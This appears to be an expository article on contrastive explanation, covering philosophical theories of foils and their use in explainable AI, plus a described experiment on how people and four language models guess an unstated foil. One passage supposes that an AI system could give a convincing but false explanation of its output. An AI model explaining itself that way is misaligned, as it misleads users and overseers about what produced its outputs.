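# Explaining an AI system's output against the alternatives that did not occur

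## What a contrastive explanation is

A contrastive explanation answers the question of why one thing happened rather than another. It cites what made the difference between the two and leaves out what they have in common. Philosophers of science developed the idea, and psychologists found that everyday explanations tend to follow it. In the late 2010s it spread through explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable to people. It matters there because people who ask why a system produced some output usually have another output in mind, and usually don't say which.

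The standard illustration is a story about Willie Sutton, a 20th-century American bank robber. A priest asks him why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "Because that's where the money is." His reply explains why a robber would pick banks over grocery stores. But the priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, and the location of the money has no bearing on that. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel brought the story into the theory of explanation in 1981. Sutton denied ever giving the answer. Mikkelson (2008), writing for the fact-checking site Snopes, quotes his autobiography, in which Sutton credits the line to "some enterprising reporter". He gives a reason there that would have answered the priest's question, which is that he enjoyed robbing banks and felt more alive inside one than at any other time.

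Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes the vocabulary for such cases from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is the event that occurred, here Sutton's robbing banks. The foil is the alternative that did not occur, against which someone wants the fact explained. The priest's foil, an honest life, was implicit because he never stated it. Sutton's reply fitted a different foil, robbing some other kind of place. A full explanation takes the fact alone and lists everything that contributed to it: Sutton's temperament, his skill, the habits of bank guards, the existence of banks. Philosophers dispute whether every why-question has a foil, though the priest's plainly did, and a question that states no foil may allow infinitely many.

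### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, proposed that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Three things determine the question, written Q = (Pₖ, X, R), where Pₖ is the fact to be explained, X is the contrast class (that fact and its alternatives), and R is the relevance relation, which determines what counts as a reason.

Pₖ is the topic, the proposition that the questioner takes to be true and asks about. X is the contrast class, a set of propositions that includes the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. In van Fraassen's example, someone asks "Why is this conductor warped?" about a conductor in a power station, and the wording doesn't specify X or R. For X, the questioner may be contrasting the conductor with the one next to it, or with its own earlier,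 straight shape. For R, they may want the events that led up to the warping, the standing conditions that let those events have their effect (a magnetic field of a certain strength, say), or the function that a warped conductor serves in the station.

A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it is committed to the claims that Pₖ is true, that every other member of X is false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to the topic and its contrast class. Some why-questions should therefore be rejected rather than answered. For example, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if they both have it.

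Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over its rivals, and whether some other answer is better. An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. Suppose the topic and nine rivals each start with a probability of 0.099, and many unlikely alternatives share the rest. An answer that lowers the topic to 0.090 but cuts each of the nine rivals to a small fraction of that still favours the topic, because the topic is now far more probable than any other member of the class.

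The weak spot in van Fraassen's theory is the relevance relation, R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's objection that he puts no limits on R. If R can be a relation of "astral influence", the positions of the planets explain the hour of a person's death. One can reply that accepted science rules such relations out, but then accepted science, much more than van Fraassen's theory, distinguishes explanations from non-explanations. The objection doesn't affect the contrast class. Any theory of explanation can grant that people choose what they want explained, and specifying a foil just makes that choice more exact.

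### The difference condition

Lipton used causes to fill the gap that van Fraassen had left open. Under his difference condition, an explanation of why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil) must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's failure to happen.

Lipton illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with a trip by the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in Australia in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Monash had invited him. If Oxford had not, the invitation explains the choice, because it was a cause of his going to Monash and nothing corresponds to it on the Oxford side. Lewis also wanted to be among good friends. That was a cause of the trip too, but it doesn't explain the choice, because he also had good friends at Oxford. If Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still be a cause of the trip, but it would no longer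 explain why he went there *rather than to Oxford*.

Lewis's rule was to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lipton argues that this accepts too many explanations. A letter from Monash would never have caused a trip to Oxford, so by Lewis's rule it explains the choice of Monash over Oxford even when both universities wrote. A simpler approach, explaining the fact by itself and then observing that it ruled out the foil, is even less adequate. Suppose Johnson and Williams are good at high altitude and Christie isn't. Altitude could then explain why Johnson beat Christie in a race but not why he beat Williams, yet under the simpler approach any explanation of Johnson's win would explain both equally well.

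An explanation with a foil can be more useful than a complete explanation. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke and an owner who is given a complete explanation of the smoke. It may not help much, because many causes of the smoke also make the car run, and removing one of those would stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* leads the owner to the fault. A complete record of the arithmetic inside a neural network would have much the same limitation.

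Naming a foil also helps the person answering. Nobody can say what would have been different beforehand if Lewis had not gone to Monash, since he might have done any number of other things. Asking why he went to Monash rather than Oxford narrows down what would have happened instead, and it holds fixed whatever the two histories share, even the parts that nobody knows about. The explainer can therefore give a good answer without knowing all the causes.

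Lipton acknowledged that his condition was unfinished. It doesn't specify what makes an absence the *corresponding* one. For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help explain why he passed over Oxford. The condition is harder to apply when there is only one history. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer for which the temperature didn't rise. Explaining an AI system's output very often poses the same problem, because there is one input, one output, and a foil that never occurred. Formal versions of the condition avoid this problem by modelling what would have happened if some cause had been different.

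### A foil is not a changed input

The foil, which is an outcome that did not occur, is easy to confuse with the changed input in a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”* (2022), a blog post from the University of Turku, separates the two with the example of a friend who bought a house. If the question is why she bought it rather than not, the foil is her not buying it. The answer is that she had the money and thought the house a good investment; had she been poor, she would not have bought it. Her being poor is the changed cause, not the foil, because the question was not about it.

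The literature uses the word "counterfactual" inconsistently. Miller notes that some authors call the foil "the counterfactual", but he reserves the word for cases where a cause did not occur. Robeer's (2018) software package, *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)*, is designed to explain why an input led to its actual outcome (the fact) rather than to an outcome of interest (the foil), and its documentation calls such explanations "counterfactual explanations".

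When a system has only two possible outputs, a designer who confuses the foil with the changed input will still give the user a usable answer. Suppose a mail filter labels each message as spam or inbox, and it marks one as spam because the message links to a blacklisted site. If the user asks why, the only foil is the inbox label, so nobody needs to name it. The changed input is the message without the link. Any change that alters the label must send the message to the inbox, so "without the link, it would not have been spam" and "without the link, it would have reached the inbox" are equivalent.

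Suppose there is also a third label, promotions, for messages that contain a discount offer and no bad link, and this message contains both the link and an offer. Deleting the link would move it to promotions. "Without the link, it would not have been spam" is still correct as a counterfactual explanation, but it doesn't help a user who expected the message in the inbox, because getting it there would require deleting both the link and the offer. Each foil now requires a different change to the input. A method that looks for the smallest change that flips the label will explain the output against the nearest foil, which may not be the one the user had in mind. This mismatch becomes more likely as the number of possible outputs grows.

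### What people want from an explanation

Miller, a computer scientist, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to one another. The first of his four main findings was that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened instead of some Q that they expected. This fits with evidence that people mostly ask about what they find abnormal.

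People also select only a few of an event's causes when they explain it. Miller describes a story of a few paragraphs, used by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in their experiments, about a Mr Jones who dies in a car accident. A chart of the story's causes has more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people name one or two. Their choice depends on what was unusual. Participants who read that Jones had taken an unfamiliar route home tended to wish he had not taken it, and those who read that he had left work early tended to wish he had not left early. Similarly, faulty seals explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, although both were needed, because oxygen is present at every launch.

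The third finding is that causes satisfy people better than probabilities. In Miller's example, a student asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Telling her that most students scored around 50% won't satisfy her. Explaining why most of them did would be better, and explaining why *she* did would be better still. People also don't simply favour the most likely explanation. Tania Lombrozo described to participants a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once, and they chose the single disease. When she gave them figures that made the combination more likely, the preference weakened but did not disappear. Probability is still relevant to whether an explanation is true, but these findings suggest that a confidence score, which many classifiers can supply without extra work, explains little by itself.

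Finally, explanations are social. The explainer passes on knowledge in something like a conversation and adapts it to what the listener seems to know. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation: say what you believe, say no more than is needed, stay relevant, and mind how you say it.

Very little of this had reached the people building explanations for AI systems. Miller and colleagues reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and judged 17 of the papers to be on topic. Eleven of these cited no research on how people explain, and one based its method on such research. Four of the 17 tested their explanations on people. Miller and colleagues called this small scan merely illustrative, but argued that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves.

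Miller's review developed that complaint into a research programme. He argued that extracting and displaying the chain of causes behind a decision is only causal attribution, and that a lay user can't be expected to make an explanation out of it. In his view, the system should give a human-like explanation that is contrastive, short, selected and fitted to the listener. The bibliographic index Scinapse lists 2,717 citations of the review.

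Most of the experiments behind the four findings concern accidents, illnesses and human conduct rather than the outputs of software, so the findings may not all apply to machines. Miller argues that people assign human traits to artificial agents and so will expect human explanations from them, which is plausible but needs testing case by case. In one study in his review that did use software, Todd Kulesza and colleagues explained song recommendations to listeners and varied how correct and how complete the explanations were. Listeners liked the correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification, which gives some reason for caution because it shows that an explanation can be too short.

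An explanation can also be human-like without being faithful, that is, without correctly reporting what produced the output. Miller writes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely explanation that convinces may in some cases be better than a likelier one that doesn't. He makes truth a necessary condition of a good explanation, but in a footnote he extends the condition to facts that are either true or "considered likely by the explainee", the person who receives the explanation. An AI system could meet that standard with a false explanation that cites the right kind of difference in the right number of words.

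## Why Elizabeth opened the door, and the countless alternatives to it

Miller's example of a why-question without a stated foil is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the questioner wondered why she didn't leave the door closed, but not if they wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. In the second case, the answer has to give a reason to choose the door, such as wanting to save electricity.

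Other foils need other explanations. Heat doesn't explain why Elizabeth opened the door rather than the window if both let in cool air. It also doesn't explain why she got up rather than Michael, unless he was comfortable. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), a book chapter, describes the same effect with Adam and the apple. "Because he was hungry" can sound true as the reason he ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but it sounds false as the reason he ate it rather than a pear, if he was hungry enough to eat whatever she handed him.

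In speech, emphasis often reveals the foil. The philosopher Khalifa points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. A speaker can mark the difference by stressing "Jane" or "chemistry". In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis gives the example of being asked why he *flew* to Brisbane. His reasons for wanting to be in Brisbane don't answer the question, because he would have had them if he had gone by train. Questions typed to an AI system usually don't mark this emphasis.

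### Counting the foils

The person, the action and the object in the door question could each have been different. With three alternatives to each, there are four possibilities for each and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. One of these is what happened, so the other 63 are foils. Some will be silly, because not every action suits every object. But the count also leaves out when and how Elizabeth opened the door. Adding three alternative times would raise the number of foils to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 − 1 = 255. Time can be divided without limit, which is one way to reach Miller's remark that the number of foils may be infinite.

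A questioner can also have several foils in mind at once, as when someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than any other fruit. Van Fraassen's contrast class allows for this because it can have any number of members. With n foils there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to choose one or more of them, so the 63 foils for the door give about 9 × 10¹⁸ possible contrast classes.

An image classifier that chooses among 1,000 labels has 999 foils for each output, few enough for a patient user to scroll through. But someone may well ask why the system labelled a photo "beagle" rather than any other breed of dog, which contrasts the output with a set of foils. The 999 labels can form about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ such sets, too many to read through.

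A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An answer of 20 tokens is about a sentence long, and there are 50,257²⁰ possible answers of that length, or about 10⁹⁴, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Some methods explain one token at a time, which reduces the number of foils to 50,256 at each step, but a user puzzled by an answer usually had a different answer in mind, not a different token.

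Nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ sequences are gibberish, and nobody wonders why the model didn't write them. Suppose that only ten tokens are plausible at each step. That still leaves 10²⁰ answers, which would take about three trillion years to read at one per second. Even two plausible tokens per step would leave more than a million answers.

These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat. Many of the 10²⁰ answers would mean the same thing in different words, and a user who expected a "no" and got a "yes" doesn't care how the model might have phrased the "no". One explanation can also cover many foils. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, notes that whatever explains a fact against a broad foil also explains it against every narrower foil that the broad one includes. If something explains why a man went to a play rather than reading a book, it also explains why he went rather than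 reading *Gravity's Rainbow* for the twenty-second time.

An explainer therefore needs only the right group of foils. But there are many ways to group 10²⁰ answers, such as by content, tone, length or caution, and only the questioner knows which grouping matters. Asking the questioner helps less as the number of foils grows. Six well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one foil among 63, but identifying one among 10²⁰ takes 67.

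### Why "rather than not" doesn't help

If the questioner names no foil, the explainer could avoid guessing one by reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" The foil is then the absence of the fact, so "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" means "Why did she open it rather than not open it?"

Not-P is a difficult foil because it covers a whole class of alternatives. Miller points out that the negation of "Elizabeth opens the door" includes all the foils he lists, and he reports Lipton's argument that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P. Elizabeth was hot, the door was unlocked, she had a free hand, and a builder had put a door there. If any one of these causes had been missing, she would not have opened the door. Each cause therefore distinguishes what happened from some way it could have failed to happen, and an explanation that omits the cause leaves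 that contrast unexplained.

No one can list every cause of an event. Lewis gives the example of a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, going back past the birth of the driver's grandmother, and further causes lie between any two that someone names. He writes that the only question about such histories is "whether they are infinite or merely enormous". A computed output has a finite history if one starts from the input, but the largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and the training that set them has a long history too.

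An explanation that gives only the most recent causes can leave out what the listener wants to know. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A man looks out of his third-floor office and sees his colleague Peter falling past the window. Somebody explains that Peter was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier, that gravity was acting on him and that nothing was in the way. Those causes are sufficient for what the man saw, but they leave him almost as puzzled as before, because he wanted to know why Peter wasn't safely inside. "The model wrote this word because the word had the highest score" is correct but has the same fault, since it covers only the last step.

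"Rather than not-P" is also vague in the way that "rather than not going to Monash" was, and it holds nothing fixed. Lipton uses a famine to show what a specific foil adds. Suppose a famine strikes India during a drought, and the government has no food reserves. Someone who asks why the famine came this year rather than in other years, when there were no reserves either, takes the lack of reserves as given, so the answer is the drought. Someone who asks why it struck India rather than other countries with a drought takes the drought as given, so the answer is the lack of reserves. Someone who asks why there was a famine rather than no famine takes neither as given.

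Lipton did allow that people sometimes ask such questions, which he called global contrasts. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) describes his rule for answering them, which is to cite an event that is present in the history of the fact and missing from as many as possible of the histories in which the fact fails. For example, someone might ask why a flagpole is 12 metres high rather than any other height. If the tallest tree at the timber merchant's was 12 metres, that explains why the pole isn't higher but not why it isn't lower, so an order for a pole of exactly 12 metres would be a better answer. The explainer can ignore remote possibilities, such as the flagpole being a watermelon.

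This rule replaces an endless list with a single cause, but it would work badly for a language model. The cause that excludes the most alternatives is probably one the questioner already takes for granted. Almost none of the 10⁹⁴ possible answers are English sentences, so the rule would favour "the model learned from English text" as the explanation of nearly anything the model wrote in English. An explainer can set the gibberish aside, as Lipton sets aside the watermelon. But then someone has to decide which alternatives are similar enough to count, which is the problem "rather than not" was supposed to avoid.

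Gijsbers (2011) still defends the reading because it gives every why-question the same form, but he also explains why it makes questions harder. When someone asks "Why P rather than Q?", the explainer can assume that one of the two happened, but when the question is "Why P rather than not-P?", the explainer can assume only that P either happened or didn't, which is true of any P. The reading may therefore be acceptable as a theory of what questions mean, but it doesn't help an explainer choose what to mention.

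### The milk that the Queen didn't put away

Even with the foil settled, the explainer still has many possible causes to choose from, because the difference between fact and foil can be something that didn't happen. In Lavelle and colleagues' example, milk goes off because Clover left it out of the fridge. But the Queen didn't put the milk back either, and neither did any trained rhesus monkeys. The milk would have stayed fresh if any of them had, so this counterfactual can't be what singles out Clover's omission as the explanation. Lavelle and colleagues call this the many absences problem.

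The problem of countless alternatives is acute for AI systems. A 20-token prompt has 21 places where the user could have inserted another token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that makes about a million possible insertions, many of which would have changed the output. It may be true that the answer would have been different if the user had written "not", but the same may be true of thousands of other words.

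Lewis's solution was to accept every absence as a cause. He wrote that an absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping people alive. He thought this sounds odd to say only because there are many reasons not to say something true. It may be irrelevant, suggest something false, or be known to everyone already. On this view, the Queen's omission is one of the causes of the sour milk, but people don't mention it because it would be inappropriate in conversation.

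Lavelle and colleagues reply that it must be simpler to leave out the irrelevant absences from the start than to admit them all and prune them afterwards. They treat an explanation as an answer to a question that the context has already helped to determine. The foil for the sour milk is fresh milk in Clover's household as it normally runs, where Clover puts the milk away and the Queen stays at home. The two histories differ only in what Clover did, so the Queen's omission was never a candidate.

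For this to work, they had to widen Lipton's difference condition so that the explainer can also cite something that is missing from the fact's history but present in the foil's. They justify this by swapping fact and foil. If the milk had stayed fresh, Clover's putting it away would have explained why it stayed fresh rather than going off. So her not putting it away should explain why it went off rather than staying fresh.

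They handle the nerve gas in the same way. In most situations "Why are we staying alive?" has no definite foil, because there are so many ways to die. The absence of gas therefore doesn't answer the question at all, rather than being a correct answer that people leave unsaid out of politeness. If people nearby are dying of gas, the question gets a foil and the absence of gas becomes a correct answer, unless the survivors are immune.

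A claim about an absence can also be wrong. Lavelle and colleagues describe a test of whether the foil results once the missing thing is supplied. In their example, a housekeeper admits that he didn't water Daisy's plant but denies that this killed it. Daisy had been overwatering it for months and it had a fungal disease, so it would have died even if he had watered it. Nobody can go back and water the plant, but with an AI system the test is often easy, because an engineer can add the missing word to the prompt and run the model again.

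Their reply to Lewis is persuasive, but it shifts much of the difficulty to specifying the foil. The foil rules out the Queen only because it includes a history, and that history depends on who normally looks after the milk. They reject responsibility as a general criterion, partly because some absences aren't anyone's omission (a plant can die from lack of sunlight), but in Clover's case the choice of cause depends on responsibility. Their reply still helps an explainer, because finding out exactly what the questioner expected to happen goes a long way towards choosing the cause.

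The foil doesn't always settle the cause completely. Suppose Clover always puts the milk away, but that morning the phone rang with news of a job interview and she forgot. Without the call, she would have put the milk back in the fridge. Lavelle and colleagues think the call may be a better explanation than her failure to put the milk away, though the latter isn't wrong. Both explanations use the same foil, but they differ in how far back the explainer goes to find the point where the two histories diverge.

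### Does every why-question have a foil?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that foils are essential to explanation. Philosophers called contrastivists hold that every explanation has a foil, stated or not, but others have steadily opposed them.

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "P rather than Q" means no more than "P and not-Q". On this view, explaining why Elizabeth opened the door rather than the window only requires explaining why she opened the door and why she didn't open the window. If Temple is right, a system that can explain its outputs one by one needs no separate method for explaining them against foils.

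Lipton used the example of Johnson's race to reject one version of this, the approach in which the fact is supposed to rule out the foil. That approach also fails when the fact and the foil could both have happened. Smith contracted paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones didn't. Smith's illness didn't protect Jones, yet one can explain why Smith rather than Jones fell ill by saying that only Smith had untreated syphilis.

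Gijsbers's 2018 paper examines a stronger argument that Lipton made against the whole approach. Lipton goes to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* is also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Explaining the contrast is therefore easier than explaining the fact, so it can't include explaining the fact.

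John Carroll, who sided with Temple, insisted that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers offers a counterexample in which a man repeatedly sticks a knife into his hand and, when asked why, says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. His answer explains why he chose the knife over the fire, but not why he is stabbing himself.

The critics could take a better position, proposed by Christopher Hitchcock, that explaining P rather than Q is explaining P *given that* one of the two happened. This handles *Jumpers*, since the explainer no longer has to account for Lipton's going out. But Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, doubts that this position still avoids contrasts, because the foil now appears in the "given that" condition.

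Other critics accept contrastive questions but deny that every question is contrastive. Miller describes a classification by Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber in which a questioner may compare an object's property with another property it could have had, with the property of a different object, or with its own property at a different time. A user might ask why a translation program chose one word over another, why it translated a colleague's sentence better, or why it did better yesterday. Van Bouwel and Weber also include plain questions, which only ask why an object has a property. They think people ask plain questions out of curiosity, to see how something fits into the world, and that a good answer traces an unbroken chain of causes. They think contrastive questions usually follow a surprise.

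This seems right about some questioners. A student who wants to know how the translation program arrives at its sentences may have no rival sentence in mind, and a step-by-step account of how the program works would suit her better than any contrast. Paul Humphreys gave a similar example from chemistry, in which a person can want to know why a piece of copper burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red. Gijsbers accepts the possibility but thinks it is marginal. Someone who rejected every foil, including "rather than no flame" and "rather than some other colour", would be asking for everything that made a difference.

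He concludes that a contrastive explanation is part of a full explanation that nobody ever gives, and that the two camps disagree only about whether to call the part or the whole an explanation. Shan replies that the distinction may not be worth keeping if nobody can give a full explanation and real explanations turn out to involve several contrasts at once. An explainer can leave this dispute open, because on either view any explanation a person receives leaves out most of the causes, and something has to determine which ones are left out.

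Lewis noticed that plain explanation has a clear advantage when an outcome is a matter of chance. The same history would have preceded the other outcome, so he concluded that no one can explain why a chance process gave one result rather than the other, however unequal the odds. One can still describe the causes that led up to the result. Language models often choose each token by a weighted random draw. If the draw was truly random, then on Lewis's view nothing in the prompt explains why the model wrote "large" rather than "big", though the prompt may explain why both words were likely. Van Fraassen's theory is more permissive, since it allows an answer to favour the fact over a foil without making the fact certain.

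The last objection is that specifying a foil does not rule out bad explanations. Kitcher and Salmon asked why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day that year, a question with a clear contrast class. From an astrological answer to it, they concluded that van Fraassen's theory lets almost anything explain almost anything.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen's theory already included the appeal to accepted science. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", so he would reject the astrological question outright, without judging how good its answer is.

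For a large neural network, however, the science of determining what is relevant to an output is incomplete. An explanation can address exactly the alternative the user had in mind and still cite something that had no influence on the output, and the user and the developer may both be unable to tell.

### What makes a foil reasonable

Lipton thought a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and foil with "a largely similar history, against which the differences stand out". If Elizabeth had left the door closed, her history would have been the same up to the moment she reached for the handle. If she had been in Peru that afternoon, much less of it would have been the same, and an explainer asked why she opened the door rather than being in Peru would not know where to start. Miller suggests an explainer could use this similarity to work out which foil a questioner has in mind.

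When the fact is a change, its history also supplies a default foil. Lavelle and colleagues note that it almost always makes sense to ask why someone died, because the foil is that he went on living as before. The door was closed, so the default foil is that it stayed closed. Most AI outputs aren't changes. A photo has no label before the classifier gives it one, so there is no earlier state that would have continued. But there is a default when a system departs from its usual output, for example when a route planner that has sent a driver the same way for months sends her another way.

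Expectation is another guide, since the foil is often what the questioner expected, but expectations differ between people. Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a dog on a sofa "basset". The dog's owner, who knows it is a beagle, wants to know why the label wasn't "beagle". A dealer who uploaded the photo to sell the sofa wants to know why it wasn't "sofa". Similarity favours the owner's foil, since a beagle looks much more like a basset than a sofa does. A system that relied on similarity alone would therefore explain to the dealer why the label wasn't "beagle".

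Norms can supply a foil even when expectations don't. Lavelle and colleagues observe that people treat a failure of responsibility as abnormal even when such failures are common. If Clover forgot the milk every week, her housemates would expect to find it on the counter but would still ask why she hadn't put it away. Similarly, someone who expects a chatbot to ignore a length limit may still ask why it didn't keep to the limit.

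Lavelle and colleagues stress that people usually rely on normal expectations and customary responsibilities but are free to ask something unusual. An engineer testing the classifier may want to know why it didn't label the dog "teapot". An explainer that infers a foil from shared history, expectation and norms is therefore guessing, and experimenters have since studied how people make this guess. Miller adds that in some applications the system could ask the user for the foil, though in others this may not be possible.

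## Why Sally opened the window, and how the unstated alternative is guessed

Similarity and expectation can suggest different foils, as they did for the dealer selling the sofa. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested which of the two better matches the foils people infer, then gave the same test to four language models.

A listener might use what Besch and Gerstenberg call prior expectation and look for the alternative that seemed most likely beforehand. The rival idea, closeness, is that the listener looks for the alternative most similar to what happened. This idea draws on a 2021 finding by Felipe De Brigard and colleagues that people judge an imagined course of events more plausible when they see it as similar to the actual one.

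Besch and Gerstenberg favored a third predictor, hindsight expectation, which is what a person thinks could have happened instead after learning what did happen. They reasoned that hearing a question can change what the explainer thinks the questioner had expected, even though asking it doesn't change what the questioner had expected. An explainer who hears "Why did Sally open the window?" learns that Sally opened the window, and some alternatives then look more likely than they did before.

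### Sally, Frank and the air conditioning

Each story in the experiment, or vignette, is three sentences long. Besch and Gerstenberg wrote three versions of the one about Sally and Frank:

- Both of them want cooler air, the air conditioning would work better than the window, and it is hotter inside than outside.
- Only Frank wants cooler air, the window would work better than the air conditioning, and it is hotter inside than outside.
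- Only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning would work better than the window, and it is hotter outside than inside.

Sally opens the window in all three versions. The alternatives are that Frank opens it, that Sally doesn't open it, and that she turns on the air conditioning. These correspond to three of the foils for Elizabeth and her door: another person, no action, and another action.

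In another scenario, Tina and Tom have a dog that needs walking every day, and Tina is on crutches. There were five such scenarios with three versions each, for a total of 15 vignettes. Besch and Gerstenberg recruited 200 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Everyone read all 15 vignettes and chose one of three options for each.

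A group of 51 people read the why-question and answered "What did the questioner mean?" For the Sally story, they chose among "instead of Frank", "instead of not opening it" and "instead of turning on the air conditioning". They were told to assume that the questioner knew as much about the scene as they did. The other three groups each supplied one of the predictors without seeing the why-question, and only the prior expectation group answered without knowing what Sally had done.

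| Predictor | People | Question | Correlation with foil choices | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | 49 | What do you think could happen next? | .58 | 33% |
| Closeness | 48 | What do you think is closest to what happened? | .62 | 37% |
| Hindsight expectation | 52 | What do you think could have happened instead? | .82 | 67% |

Besch and Gerstenberg calculated the correlations across 45 options, three in each of 15 vignettes. For each option, they paired the percentage of a predictor group that chose it with the percentage of the foil group that did. Hindsight expectation correlated best with the foil choices, and alone it explained about twice as much of their variation as either of the other two predictors.

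The three percentages for a vignette must add up to 100, so the 45 figures aren't independent. Besch and Gerstenberg therefore ran a second analysis on the individual choices, comparing each predictor with a forecast that treated all three options as equally likely. Hindsight expectation beat that forecast easily, and closeness beat it by less. Prior expectation did worse than the forecast because it often assigned high probabilities to alternatives that few people took to be the foil.

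### What the outcome reveals

Besch and Gerstenberg explain the advantage of hindsight with the version in which it is hotter outside. To a reader who doesn't yet know what Sally will do, no one outcome seems clearly the most likely. Frank wants cooler air, so he may act himself. Opening the window wouldn't cool the room, so Sally may well leave it shut. The air conditioning would work, so she may turn that on. Once the reader learns that Sally opened the window, it follows that she must have had some reason to act, perhaps because she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour. The air conditioning was the sensible way to cool the room, so turning it on becomes the most likely foil.

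An AI system's output can have the same effect. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to recommend a restaurant and wonders whether it will pick the Italian place or the Indian one. It recommends a restaurant in another city. If the user then asks why, the foil is almost certainly a nearby restaurant of any cuisine, although the user hadn't thought about location before the answer. A system that took its own second most likely answer as the foil could miss this, because that answer reflects what was probable before the output.

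It is harder to say how much better hindsight expectation predicts the foil than prior expectation does. With all three predictors in one model, the variance explained rose only from 67% to 72%. The coefficients were 1.16 for hindsight expectation, 0.10 for closeness and −0.37 for prior expectation. Each coefficient estimates how many percentage points an option gains as a foil when that predictor rises by one point and the other two stay the same. Taken literally, the negative coefficient would mean that people avoid choosing an option as a foil because it was likely beforehand.

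Besch and Gerstenberg warn against that reading. The answers of the prior expectation and hindsight groups correlate at .86, so the two groups mostly favoured the same options. The combined model can separate the two predictors only through the few options on which the groups differed. When predictors overlap this much, a predictor's coefficient can shrink or change sign even if it correlates with foil choices on its own, as prior expectation does. The model does support the claim that hindsight adds explanatory power. The published correlations imply that prior expectation and closeness together would explain about 43% of the variance, compared with 72% when hindsight is included.

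Some of that advantage may come from the wording of the tasks. The hindsight and foil groups both knew that Sally had opened the window, and both chose what belonged after the word "instead", so their questions were nearly the same. The prior expectation group's options also overlapped. "Sally does not open the window" is true if Frank opens it or if Sally turns on the air conditioning, so it was a safe prediction for anyone unsure what would happen next. That could have made prior expectation look like a worse guide than it is.

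The groups also consisted of different people, so the experiment shows that the alternatives one group finds likely in hindsight are mostly the ones another group takes to be the foil. It doesn't show that anyone works out the foil by first considering what seems likely in hindsight, though that is a natural reading. This may not matter much to someone designing an explainer, since the correlation is useful either way.

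### The same test on four language models

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the vignettes to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They ran the last two, which are small models, on their own hardware. For each vignette and each of the four questions, they drew 50 answers from each model, with some randomness in the sampling and no memory of earlier answers. The models could reply only with the letter of an option.

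| | Favourite foil matched people's | Favourite hindsight answer matched people's | Cross-entropy | Variance in foil choices explained by hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 1.65 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 2.10 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 2.63 | 3% |
| People | | | 0.86 | 67% |

Picking options at random would match people's favourite foil in 5 of the 15 vignettes on average, so Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance and Mistral-7B did barely better. The two larger models usually agreed with the majority. Llama-3.1-70B's lead of two vignettes over GPT-5.2 is too small to rank it higher.

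Cross-entropy here measures how badly the spread of a model's 50 answers predicts the spread of people's choices, so a lower score is better. The human score of 0.86 comes from using one half of the participants to predict the other. A program that chose each of the three options equally often would score 1.10, whatever people chose. All four models scored worse than that, including the one that agreed with the majority on 12 vignettes.

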